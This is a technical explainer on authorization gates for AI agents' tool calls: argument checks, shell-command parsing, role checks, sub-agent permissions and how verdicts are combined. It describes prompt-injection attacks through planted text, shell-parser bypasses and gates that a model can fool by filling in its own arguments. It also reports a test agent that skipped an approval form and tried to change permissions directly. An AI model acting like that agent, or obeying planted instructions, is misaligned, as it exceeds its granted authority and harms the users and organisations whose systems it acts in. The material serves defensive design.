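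A deny rule that tests one parameter can miss a call that omits it. Claude Code never matches a rule against an omitted parameter, so a rule that denies every value of `model` doesn't catch a call that relies on the default.

AWS's refund policy is a risky allow rule because it restricts the tool, the user and the amount, but not the recipient. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a second version that changes the user name but still omits the recipient. Both are teaching examples, and they would be safe if the refund tool paid customers only what they were owed. Without such a tool, a team that copied either policy would permit a payment of 499 to anybody.

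A check can allow a call based on one parameter when no other parameter affects what the call would touch. For example, `read_file` takes only a path, so if its schema rejects additional fields, a rule about that path covers the whole call.

### Two readings of the same call

Everything so far assumes that the gate and the tool interpret each value the same way. If they don't, the gate approves one action and the tool carries out a different one unchecked.

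A simple form of this problem arose in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2026. The July version copies the tool's name, and any arguments the server chooses, from the body of a request into its headers, so that network equipment can sort requests without reading their bodies. A gateway may then apply its rules to the region named in a header while the server acts on a different region named in the body. MCP requires any server that processes the body to reject a request if the two disagree. The Agentic AI Foundation says the body "stays the source of truth". The protocol also calls for servers to compare whole numbers as numbers, so that 42.0 and 42 don't count as a conflict. A gateway that relies on the headers should also refuse older versions of the protocol, which don't require the server to compare them with the body.

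Shell commands are much harder to judge, because a shell's language is large and full of special cases. In the usual design, the gate parses the command, checks the parts against its rules and, if they pass, sends the original text to the shell, which parses it again. The two parsers can disagree about where one command ends and the next begins. Even if they agree, the program that receives the arguments interprets them in its own way. For example, a program that normally displays text may treat one of its arguments as the name of a file to overwrite. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared the decisions of the checkers in eight production coding agents with what a real shell did, and every checker allowed some commands whose effects broke the test policy.

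MCP compares the two readings and rejects a mismatch. That can't be done here, because nobody knows how the shell has read a command until it runs, so Li proposes having only one reading.

### ShellPlan: check the plan, then run the plan

Li's gate, ShellPlan, compiles each command once into a typed plan. The plan is a tree of individual commands, each with separate fields for the program, its arguments, any variable settings and any input or output files. ShellPlan accepts only a strict subset of Bash, the most common shell on Linux, and holds everything else for approval.

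ShellPlan then checks that each program in the plan is on the policy's list. For 20 common utilities, it also has a specification of the options and the number of file names that the program may receive, and anything outside the specification needs approval. An earlier prototype parsed commands only once but lacked these specifications, and it allowed 32 of 55 attack cases that misused the arguments of approved utilities.

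If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts each program directly, giving the operating system the program and a finished list of arguments without passing the text to a shell. Some arguments, such as a pattern that expands to a list of file names, take their final form only at that point, so ShellPlan repeats the checks just before each program starts.

ShellPlan is equally strict about output files. It walks down from the workspace folder one step at a time and refuses to follow links. It also refuses to overwrite a file with more than one name (hard links, in Unix terms), because each name leads directly to the data and resolving one doesn't reveal the others. Li tested this in 1,000 rounds while another program kept swapping a folder for a link to somewhere outside the workspace, and no write landed outside. In 741 of those rounds, however, ShellPlan crashed out of the operation when the folder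 disappeared, so fewer than 1,000 rounds tested its defences.

For the main test, Li ran candidate attacks in real Bash inside an isolated container and recorded which programs started and which files changed. Only commands that produced an effect forbidden by the policy counted as attack cases, so a gate got no credit for refusing a malformed command that would have done nothing. ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 cases, which came from six sets drawn from published security advisories, combinations of shell syntax, templates, mutations and misuse of approved utilities.

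The 4,174 cases are less varied than they may appear, because 2,685 came from the mutation set and Li didn't remove duplicates across sets. Li also designed both the gate and the tests. Two audits of earlier versions had found 14 security flaws, which suggests that a determined outsider might find more. The tests covered unwanted writes and program launches, but not leaks of files through permitted commands.

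Li then gave ten models 19 tasks each, nine of them attacks and ten harmless, with no person available to approve anything:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Median time spent in the gate per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 0 ms |
| A language model as judge | 6 of 90 | 87 of 100 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 of 90 | 74 of 100 | 1.28 ms |

The 1.28-millisecond delay is negligible, but agents completed 19 fewer harmless tasks with ShellPlan than with no gate. Fifteen of those losses came from four tasks whose prompts deliberately specified shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and the other four came from ordinary development work. Stronger models lost fewer tasks because they rewrote refused commands in a form that ShellPlan accepts. The six frontier models completed all 60 harmless tasks without a gate and 56 with ShellPlan, while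 the four smaller models fell from 33 of 40 to 18. If a person had been available to approve held commands, some of the failures would have been requests for approval instead.

ShellPlan did less well on recordings of real agents. It admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one collection and none of 108 in another, where the agent began every command by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li considers this fixable, but it shows that a strict gate can be useless if an agent routinely does something the gate doesn't support.

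### What the values leave out

Free text passes a type check whatever it contains. If the shop gave its agent a tool for writing to customers, the gate could confirm the recipient's address but not whether the message was true or revealed another customer's details. Pattern matching finds some secrets in text, since passwords and access keys often have a recognisable shape. The detector Sigdel and Baral applied to tool outputs found 87.5% of the secrets they had planted, but only about one in six of its detections was right. It would also miss a salary written out in words.

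Code passed as an argument is opaque for a similar reason. One of MCP's own examples is a database tool with two arguments, `region` and `query`. A gate can compare the region with a list, but the query is a small program whose effect depends on its whole text and on the data in the tables. The gate must either parse the query, at the risk of interpreting it differently from the database, or treat the argument as unknown. ShellPlan holds programs that run code, such as Python, for approval.

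The gate also can't check files that a program opens by itself. Claude Code applies its deny rules to files named in common shell commands, but not to a search that reads a whole folder without naming the files in it, or to a script that opens files while it runs. ShellPlan has the same limit. When Li replayed recorded commands under a wider policy that also allowed a test runner, ShellPlan admitted 398 of them, and 44 had effects that the policy prohibited. All 44 were test runs. Each command line named a permitted program with permitted arguments, but the project's own code made the forbidden writes, which only a sandbox around the running process could have stopped.

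## Role checks: judging a call by whose authority it uses

A role check decides whether to allow a tool call based on the permissions of the person or agent on whose authority the model makes it. For example, a refund of 450 may be fine when a manager requests it and wrong when a clerk does. The two calls are identical, so keyword lists and argument inspection can't distinguish them.

In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to roles and gives each user one or more roles. The user may do anything that at least one of those roles permits. Suppose the shop keeps its refund limit of 200 for clerks but lets managers refund up to 1,000 and read the payroll. When a clerk becomes a manager, the shop changes that person's role assignment without changing the rules.

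Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces the fixed role with a rule about attributes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds: attributes of the subject who acts, the object, the action and the environment. The shop could let a clerk read a case file only if the file belongs to the clerk's own branch and the shop is open. With roles alone, it would need a separate clerk role for every branch. But each attribute has to be correct and reach the gate in time.

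Both models need a sign-in to establish who the user is, but a valid sign-in doesn't determine what an agent may do for that user.

### Whose permissions count when an agent acts

When an agent issues a refund, there are several parties whose authority the payment system could check, rather than the single clerk who would issue it by hand. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers of authority: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool or service being called.

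Suppose all staff use the shop's agent, which reaches the payment system through a single service account (an account that belongs to a program). The shop gives the account a limit of 1,000 because some of the staff are managers. When a junior clerk asks the agent for a refund of 450, the payment system checks the amount against the service account's limit and pays. The clerk can now issue refunds up to a manager's limit, though nobody decided to allow it, and the payment log records only the service account.

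*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition for this failure. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, the failure occurs when (user, resource) is not in *R* but (agent, resource) is. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent with administrative access for everyone's salary.

The intersection rule prevents this. The gate allows a call only if the user and the agent each have permission for it, so the clerk's limit through the agent is the smaller of 200 and 1,000. The table compares this rule with checking only the user or only the agent, and assumes that the shop has given its agent no access to the payroll.

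| Call | User permitted? | Agent permitted? | Check the agent only | Check the user only | Check both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's session, refund of 450 | No | Yes | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Manager's session, refund of 450 | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Manager's session, agent opens the payroll | Yes | No | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Clerk's session, refund of 45 that only a planted instruction asked for | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow |

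Checking only the user would fix the junior clerk's case, but it would give every agent all the permissions of whoever is using it. A manager's agent could open the payroll after reading a letter that contained hostile instructions. Checking the agent's own, narrower permissions as well prevents this.

No combination stops the call in the last row, because the clerk and the agent are both allowed to issue such a refund, even though the clerk never asked for it. A scheduled job has no user in its session, so the shop has to give the job a narrow role of its own or name a person whose permissions it will use.

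### The confused deputy

Programs with more authority than their users caused this trouble long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output.

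The compiler also kept a billing file, which it could write to and ordinary users couldn't. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, recounts that a user gave the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records. The compiler had its own authority over the billing file and the user's authority over the user's directory, and the check didn't establish which applied to this request.

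A confused deputy is a program led into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's subtitle is "or why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a file and carries the right to use it. If users had to hand the compiler a capability for their output file, they couldn't direct output to the billing file, because no user would hold a capability for it.

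*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues that the classic remedies don't carry over directly to agents. Those remedies assume a deputy that can tell instructions from data and can therefore work out whose authority it is using. A language model can't do this reliably, so the paper concludes that no security argument may depend on the model doing it correctly.

A role check therefore shouldn't rely on the model to identify the user. Many services hold data for several client companies, called tenants. The program making a request names the tenant, the service confirms that the program may act for that tenant, and a filter removes everybody else's data. If a model writes the request, it also writes the tenant's name. When the agent's connection may act for many tenants, the service will accept whichever of them the model names, and every control will have worked as designed. The shop would have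 the same problem if `issue_refund` took a `clerk_id` argument. The harness should instead attach the clerk's identity from the signed-in session, where the model can't change it.

Writers on agents use "confused deputy" for two different situations. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* uses it for cases where the user lacks a permission that the agent has. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses it for planted text that gets an agent to use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal, whatever the user's own permissions. The intersection rule fully handles the salary request, but against planted text it only limits the damage to what the user and the agent are both allowed to do.

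### How identity travels with a call

To apply the intersection rule, the service receiving the call has to know both parties. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala gives the example of an employee, Emily, who asks her company's assistant for view access to a client's usage dashboard. The quick solution is to let the assistant use an administrator's account, but then the log shows an administrator granting access and doesn't mention Emily.

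Vuppala points to two extensions of OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act in another without giving it a password. With Token Exchange, the agent obtains a credential that records both Emily and the agent, so the dashboard application can tell the agent's calls from her own. With Rich Authorization Requests, the credential can name one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard, whereas an ordinary permission might cover every dashboard. With either extension, Emily's employer still has to decide what she may delegate, and the receiving application has to enforce that decision.

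In Vuppala's design, Emily confirms exactly what the agent will submit, and the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the only permitted action, filing one request for view access. The record expires if unused, and the request system accepts it only once. If the connection fails and the agent resends the request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

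These limits matter even without an attacker. When Vuppala's team tested such an assistant, a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. In the design Vuppala recommends, the application refuses that call because the agent's connection can only check access. A separate service holds the credential for changing it. Once the approver signs off, that service takes the details from the stored record, not from the agent, and confirms that Emily is still eligible. This is complete mediation at the application, and it catches a job change that happened after the check at the agent's gate.

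When an agent reads data, the data source often has to check permissions. A gate in the harness can confirm that a clerk may search the case files, but only the database has the information to tell which of the 40 matching records belong to the clerk's branch. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend limiting each query to the user's existing role or attribute permissions and filtering the results before they reach the model. The filtering has to come first because once a forbidden record is in the model's context, the model can repeat it in free text, which no check on arguments will reliably catch.

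A credential can also be lost or stolen when it is passed along. *Delegation Without Trust* lists the theft and reuse of bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, among the main threats to multi-agent systems. A thief can do much less with a credential that covers one action and expires within minutes than with a shared administrator's password.

### What a sub-agent may do

Many agents delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, a second run of a model with its own instructions and tools. If the child has permissions that its parent lacks, the parent can get forbidden work done by asking the child, which makes the child a confused deputy. To prevent this, the intersection rule has to continue down the chain:

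effective permissions = user's ∩ agent's ∩ sub-agent's

Each further delegation can remove permissions but never add any, so even a hijacked sub-agent can't do anything its parent couldn't. Surapani and colleagues likewise describe delegation in a well-formed system as narrowing permissions at every step.

In the source code of eleven coding agents, Barbaste and colleagues found that nine support sub-agents, and that few apply this rule in full. Six of the nine show the range:

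| Coding agent | What determines the child's permissions |
|---|---|
| Hermes | The tools that the child's settings and the parent have in common, minus six blocked tools |
| Codex | The parent's sandbox and command policy, plus a filtered set of tools |
| OpenCode | The parent's deny rules and its rules on outside folders, plus the child's own rules |
| Claude Code (workers under a coordinator) | A fixed list of 16 tools |
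| Gemini CLI | The tool list in the child's own definition |
| Pi (through an example extension) | The tool list in the child's own definition |

Hermes comes closest to the intersection rule. A comment in its code states that a "subagent must not gain tools the parent lacks", and the tools it blocks include those for starting further sub-agents and contacting the user.

OpenCode passes a parent agent's prohibitions down to its child agents, but no other limits. If the parent has to ask before running a command, the child may be able to run it without asking, depending on its own rules. When only the child's definition sets its permissions, whoever writes it has to consider every parent that might call that child. Gemini CLI's built-in general-purpose sub-agent, for example, can use every registered tool.

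A fixed tool list keeps a sub-agent's permissions predictable, but they can still be broad. The 16 tools in Claude Code's list include two shells and the file-editing tools, so most of the limits on a sub-agent still come from argument rules and the sandbox. Claude Code's background sub-agents can't show the user a question, so an *ask* verdict becomes a denial. Users can also block a particular sub-agent by name with a deny rule such as `Agent(Explore)`.

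Barbaste and colleagues examined releases from July 2026, using a circulated copy of the source code for Claude Code. These products change within weeks, so the table is better evidence of the range of designs than of how any one product behaves today.

### Hiding a tool or refusing the call

If a role lacks permission to use a tool, the harness can leave the tool out of the list it gives the model, or it can list the tool and refuse the call. OpenCode hides a tool when a rule denies every use of it. Gemini CLI's planning mode shows the model the full list but permits calls only to read-only tools.

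Hiding a tool keeps the model from planning around something it can't use, and makes a planted instruction to use it less likely to work. But the shop can only hide whole tools. It can hide `archive_customer` from clerks, but it can't hide only the refunds above 200. An agent that doesn't know a tool exists also can't tell the clerk that a manager could do the job. Refusing the call with a reason gives the agent that information and leaves a record of the attempt.

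The harness still has to refuse calls to hidden tools, because a model can pick up a tool's name from an earlier message or a document. It also matters whether the refusal raises a security event. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) points out that in LlamaIndex, a widely used library for building agents, a call to a missing tool returns a "not found" message to the model and raises no security event.

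The larger danger is treating an agent's access to a tool as permission for every call to it. Mellafe Zuvic audited LlamaIndex, the LangChain and LangGraph libraries, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent can reach, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and denies calls that fail. Developers can add such a check, and Mellafe Zuvic describes the gap as a design issue and does not claim a specific vulnerability.

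To demonstrate it, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to a stranger's account in a simulated payment system. LangChain's default code executed it. ScopeGate, the paper's own gate, denied the same call because the account wasn't on a list of verified accounts that the operator keeps outside the model's reach. ScopeGate also denied all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried again, and it allowed all ten harmless test calls. The prepared attacks had exposed an error in an earlier prototype, which accepted "not a number" as a refund amount. The tests are small and come from the gate's only author, but the audit doesn't rely on statistics, and anyone can check it by reading the same public code.

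### Why a role is too broad for one task

A role has to permit everything its holder does in a year. The clerk's role permits refunds to every customer, but the current task concerns only customer C-318's broken lamp. During that task, permission to issue any other refund only gives an attacker something to exploit or lets the model issue one by mistake.

The same tool can be necessary in one task and dangerous in another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sending email, which an agent must do if the user wants to update Alice. If the user only wants a summary of unread messages, the same permission lets a planted instruction make the agent send the inbox to a stranger. An administrator can't write a role for every request users might make, so Progent has a language model write a policy for each task and uses ordinary code to enforce it.

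### Progent: permissions that widen only with approval

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids calls that meet those conditions. Progent denies any call that no rule allows.

In the paper's worked example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy model proposes allowing three more tools. This widens the policy, so somebody has to approve it. When the agent finds that the account is called `alice`, the model proposes restricting posts to that recipient, and Progent applies the change automatically. One of the recent messages then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox.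 Even if this instruction led the policy model to propose an email tool, the change would widen the policy and again need approval.

Progent checks each policy change with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing and takes effect without approval. Otherwise, it needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

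Progent was tested on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten scenarios. GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the policies.

| | Attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded on ASB |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% | 70.3% |
| Progent, every widening approved automatically | 1.0% | 3.9% |

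The agent still completed about the same share of ordinary tasks. A simpler defence on AgentDojo, which had a model hide the tools a task didn't seem to need, stopped fewer attacks and reduced task completion more, because it could only remove a tool or leave it unrestricted.

In the main experiments, however, Shi and colleagues approved every widening automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver therefore never blocked a permission, so the results don't test monotonic confinement. The fall from 39.9% to 1.0% instead shows how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. The initial policy alone, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each widening, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed approval.

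*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a language model to filter out malicious instructions, and that manually written policies are error-prone. The first objection holds when approval is automatic. If a person reviews each widening of permissions, the outcome depends on that person instead, and Shi and colleagues concede that users will sometimes approve the wrong thing.

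Progent first appeared in April 2025, and its headline figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they are now mostly of historical interest. In the paper's own further tests, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without a defence, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

### ActGov: a task baseline plus fixed rules

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the task but fixes the rules before the agent runs. Its policy has three layers. Task permissions cover the fewest tools and resources needed for the user's request. Hard invariants, such as a ban on sending data out on instructions found in untrusted text, apply to every task. Procedural obligations set conditions for uncertain cases. In the shop, the task permissions for the lamp case would cover one file and one refund. An invariant could forbid payment to an account number that appears only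 in a customer's letter, and an obligation could require confirmation if the agent had identified the customer by surname alone.

At run time, ActGov reduces each call and its context to a fixed set of facts. Code derives some directly, such as whether an earlier approval is still outstanding. A language model supplies others by choosing from a short list of values, such as a label for where an argument came from. Deterministic rules then give the verdict. The model answers only narrow questions, but a wrong answer can still produce a wrong verdict because the rules don't check its labels.

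A language model also drafts the rules in advance, using tool descriptions, harmless tasks and records of past attacks. A solver searches every combination of facts for one that breaks a stated safety property, and administrators review the result. For the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted the policies over ten rounds with human review. Zhang and colleagues used half of the attack cases for this and kept the other half for testing, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder set in which the agent has to follow some legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent:

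| | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo, ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDyn, no defence | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn, ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn, Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |

ActGov reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn from between 3.6% and 11.1% to at most 0.7% across the four models tested. Of the 280 attacks in the test half, one or two succeeded per model, down from 10 to 31. Few attacks had succeeded even without ActGov, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent completed about one-fifth fewer ordinary tasks once ActGov was added.

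Without a defence, only 3.6% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-4o mini in these tests, compared with 39.9% against GPT-4o in Progent's. Both models date from 2024, so newer models can't fully explain why so few attacks succeeded here. The two teams probably used attacks of different strength, so their headline reductions aren't comparable.

The direct comparison also needs caution, because ActGov's developers ran Progent themselves. On AgentDojo, Progent completed more tasks than ActGov with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and fewer with the other three models. Its sharp drop on AgentDyn is plausible, because the agent there often learns what to do from outside material, and a policy written from the user's request has the least information in those cases. But ActGov had been tuned on half of the AgentDyn attacks, with people reviewing its rules.

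ActGov's results depend heavily on that preparation. When Zhang and colleagues removed the human review and had various models draft the rules from half of the practice material, task completion on AgentDyn fell from 60.0% to between 28.3% and 53.3%. When they applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks. With the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. A company that installs ActGov with somebody else's rules should expect the agent to complete few ordinary tasks, and to be safe mainly for that reason.

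Permissions for a single task also can't stop an attack that stays within the task. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks, such as planted text that persuades an agent to prefer one seller's product among several valid options. In the shop, a customer's letter might persuade the agent that a lamp worth 45 had cost 180. The refund would go to the right customer for the right case and fall below the clerk's limit, and both the clerk and the agent would have permission to issue it.

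## Combining the three checks into one verdict

The three checks can return different results for the same call, but the harness must either run the call, hold it or refuse it. The gate therefore needs a rule for combining the results into one verdict. It also needs a verdict for calls that no rule covers and for cases where a check crashes.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, define this decision as a function. Agentao is a harness that developers can build into their own applications, and its gate has the form

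D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, ask, deny}

where T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the current state of the run and P the policy. A single rule contains a test on the tool's name, a test on the arguments, a test on the state, and the verdict that applies when a call passes all three tests. The formula has no separate place for the user, so a role check works only if the harness records the user's identity in the state.

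Who supplies each input also matters. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a rule lets an agent reply to a customer only if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. The comparison is deterministic, but the model fills in that argument, so a model misled by planted text can write 0.95 and pass the check.

### The strictest verdict wins

The simplest way to combine the checks is to rank the verdicts, with *deny* above *ask* and *ask* above *allow*, and return the highest one. In Python, the whole gate fits in a few lines:

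```python
STRICTNESS = {"allow": 0, "ask": 1, "deny": 2}

def gate(call, session, policy):
    verdicts = []
    for check in (keywords, arguments, role):
        try:
            verdicts.append(check(call, session, policy))
        except Exception:
            verdicts.append("deny")
    return max(verdicts, key=STRICTNESS.get)
```

With this rule, the order of the checks doesn't affect the verdict, and a new check can make the gate stricter but never looser. A security team can therefore add one without studying the others. However, no check can grant an exception to another check's denial.

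If all three checks return *allow* when no rule matches, the gate will allow calls that nobody considered. At least one check therefore has to deny any call it doesn't explicitly permit. In the shop, the role check can do this by listing the tools a clerk may use and denying all others.

The gate should also finish the automatic checks before it requests human approval. Otherwise the word "refund" might trigger an approval request for a payment of 900, and the clerk might approve the payment before the check on amounts had run.

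If anything changes the arguments after a check, the earlier verdict no longer applies. Developers can attach scripts, called hooks, that rewrite a call. When a hook rewrites a call in Docker's agent, the harness reapplies its mandatory checks and permission rules, and a new *ask* verdict requires a new confirmation.

### How precedence changes the result

Products don't all rank the verdicts this way. Suppose a developer lets a coding agent run `git` commands without confirmation, except `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared server. The policy has two rules: allow `git *` and ask `git push *`. The agent requests `git push origin main`, which matches both rules.

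If a push matches both an ask rule and an allow rule, Claude Code asks, because it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. It gives no priority to more specific rules. Docker's agent checks deny, then allow, then ask, so it runs the push without asking. OpenCode uses the last matching rule, so the result depends on which rule comes later in the file. Its documentation therefore puts broad rules first and exceptions after them.

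A second pair of rules has the opposite purpose. The developer denies `git *` but allows `git status *`, which only displays information.

| System | Precedence | `git push origin main` with allow `git *`, ask `git push *` | `git status` with deny `git *`, allow `git status *` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, ask, allow | Ask | Deny |
| Docker's agent | Deny, allow, ask | Allow | Deny |
| OpenCode, specific rule last | Last match | Ask | Allow |
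| OpenCode, broad rule last | Last match | Allow | Deny |
| Cedar | Forbid over permit | No *ask* verdict available | Deny |

Only OpenCode can express "no `git` except `git status`" with these two rules. Claude Code has a narrower exception for file paths. In a list of deny rules, a pattern that starts with `!` exempts files only from patterns earlier in the list. A user can therefore block all `.env` files, which often contain passwords, except `sample.env`.

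Cedar, AWS's policy language, evaluates every policy and lets one matching forbid override any number of permits. Exceptions go inside the forbid policy, as in a documentation example that forbids viewing photos tagged "Private" unless the viewer owns them. The designers chose this so that people can understand a forbid policy without knowing about any permit, including any added later. AWS summarizes the design as "Default deny, forbid wins, no ordering". Cedar returns only *allow* or *deny*, so a harness that uses it has to add *ask* itself.

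These differences matter when people move rules between products. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex includes an importer for Claude Code's settings. Imported rules keep their meaning only if the new harness ranks verdicts the same way. Under Docker's precedence, the developer in the example would no longer be asked about `git push` and would see no error.

### When several people write the rules

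A company, a user and a project's author may each write rules for the same agent. In Claude Code, if any settings file denies a call, no other file or command-line option can allow it. Docker's agent merges the user's global lists with each agent's own lists, and a deny from either source blocks the call.

OpenCode puts an agent's own rules after the global ones, so an agent's *allow* rule can cancel a global *deny*. To compensate, OpenCode runs a separate set of policies after the ordinary rules. These policies can turn *allow* or *ask* into *deny* but can't grant anything, and a project can't override the ones that a company manages centrally. OpenCode also returns the strictest verdict when one operation touches several files, so a patch to five files fails if the rules deny any one of them.

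Anthropic documents an exception to Claude Code's strict treatment of denials. A mod, which is an add-on that users can install, may approve a call that a deny rule refuses. By default, a mod can do this only if the machine has no company-managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

A check can also come too late in the sequence to have any effect. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, evaluates hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode and allow rules, and only then calls a function supplied by the developer. If the shop put its refund limit in that function and also listed `issue_refund` as an allowed tool, the allow rule would approve every refund before the function could check the limit. The TypeScript version of the SDK warns about this mistake. Anthropic recommends putting such checks in a hook, because hooks run even for calls that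 a later step would approve automatically.

### Calls that no rule mentions

Agent products often depart from default deny:

| System | Verdict when no rule matches |
|---|---|
| Cedar, including AWS's gateway for agents | Deny |
| Claude Code in `dontAsk` mode | Deny, except for calls that never need approval |
| Claude Code in default mode | Ask, with the same exception |
| OpenCode | Ask, but the built-in rules match every call |
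| Docker's agent | Depends on the safety mode |
| Agentao | Allow, unless the tool's definition requires confirmation |

The exception in Claude Code covers read-only shell commands, file reads inside the working directory and calls that start a sub-agent. If a developer chooses `dontAsk` mode and lists three permitted tools, the agent can therefore do somewhat more than use those three tools.

OpenCode's fallback is *ask*, but it never applies because the base policy starts with a rule that allows every action on every resource. According to the July 2026 documentation, OpenCode's standard agent asked before reading or editing files outside the project. The current defaults allow both, so anyone who relied on being asked now has to write a rule for it.

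Setting names can also mislead. In Anthropic's SDK, `allowed_tools` only approves the listed tools in advance, although its name suggests a complete allowlist. If a developer lists `Read` and also selects `bypassPermissions` mode, the agent can still write files and run shell commands. To find out which default applies, a developer can register a harmless tool that no rule mentions and see what happens when the agent calls it.

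### When a check fails

A check may crash, run out of time or receive a value it can't interpret. The gate can then deny the call, ask a person to decide, or continue without that check. Denying the call interrupts legitimate work, and continuing may let a harmful call through without anyone noticing the fault.

If a policy produces an error, Cedar ignores that policy and decides from the others. The designers considered denying every request that triggers an error, but they worried that an application running well with 100 policies would start refusing everything if a faulty 101st were added. According to a comment in Cedar's source code, they debated other ways of handling errors, but skipping the faulty policy is the only one available so far.

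When Cedar can't evaluate a policy, it skips it. Skipping a permit takes a permission away from the user, which is safe because Cedar denies by default, but skipping a forbid removes a prohibition. For example, the shop might permit clerks to issue refunds and forbid any refund to a customer whose record has the `fraud_hold` attribute set to true. If an old record lacks the attribute, Cedar skips the forbid and the permit lets the refund through.

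The shop could prevent this by moving the condition into the permit. An error would then lead to a denial unless another permit covers the call. Cedar also returns a list of errors with each decision, so the shop's harness could deny or hold any call with an error listed. Developers should understand how Cedar treats errors before they write policies, according to Cedar's security guide. The guide also describes how to validate policies against a schema, which can find some faults before any request arrives.

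Other systems are stricter. OpenCode returns an error instead of running a shell command that its scanner can't analyse safely. In Claude Code, an allow rule with an unusable path pattern approves nothing, while a deny or ask rule with one still protects the exact path as written. But Claude Code also accepts some rules that never match anything. For example, a deny rule written as `Grep(docs/**)` doesn't stop the search tool from searching that folder, because Claude Code checks searches only against `Read` rules. A team should therefore test each deny rule with a call that it ought to block.

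An unanswered *ask* is also a failure, and the safe verdict is *deny*, since no one has agreed to the call. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code denies any call it would otherwise ask about. OpenCode rejects permission requests in an unattended run unless the user started it with `--auto`, which approves them.

### Seven calls through one gate

In the following example, a clerk asks the shop's agent to deal with customer C-318's broken lamp. The keyword list requires confirmation for any call that contains "delete", "refund" or "send". Argument inspection allows file reads under `/cases/` and refunds of up to 200, which is the clerk's limit. The role check determines whether a clerk may use the tool at all, and the shop lets only managers archive customers.

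| Call | Keyword list | Arguments | Role | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `/cases/318/note.txt` | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read `/cases/../suppliers/prices.csv` | Allow | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Refund 40 to C-318 | Ask | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| Refund 900 to C-318 | Ask | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Archive C-318 | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Read `/cases/delete-policy.txt` | Ask | Allow | Allow | Ask |
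| Read `/cases/402/letter.txt` | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Only argument inspection catches the path that leads outside `/cases/`, and only the role check stops the clerk's agent from archiving a customer. If either check were removed, a forbidden call would run.

The keyword list triggers two questions and no denials. One question is a false alarm about a document on deletion policy. The other is about a legitimate refund, and the shop may well want a person to confirm refunds. An ask rule on `issue_refund` could require the same confirmation without flagging the document. With Docker's precedence, neither question would appear, because an allow rule covers both calls.

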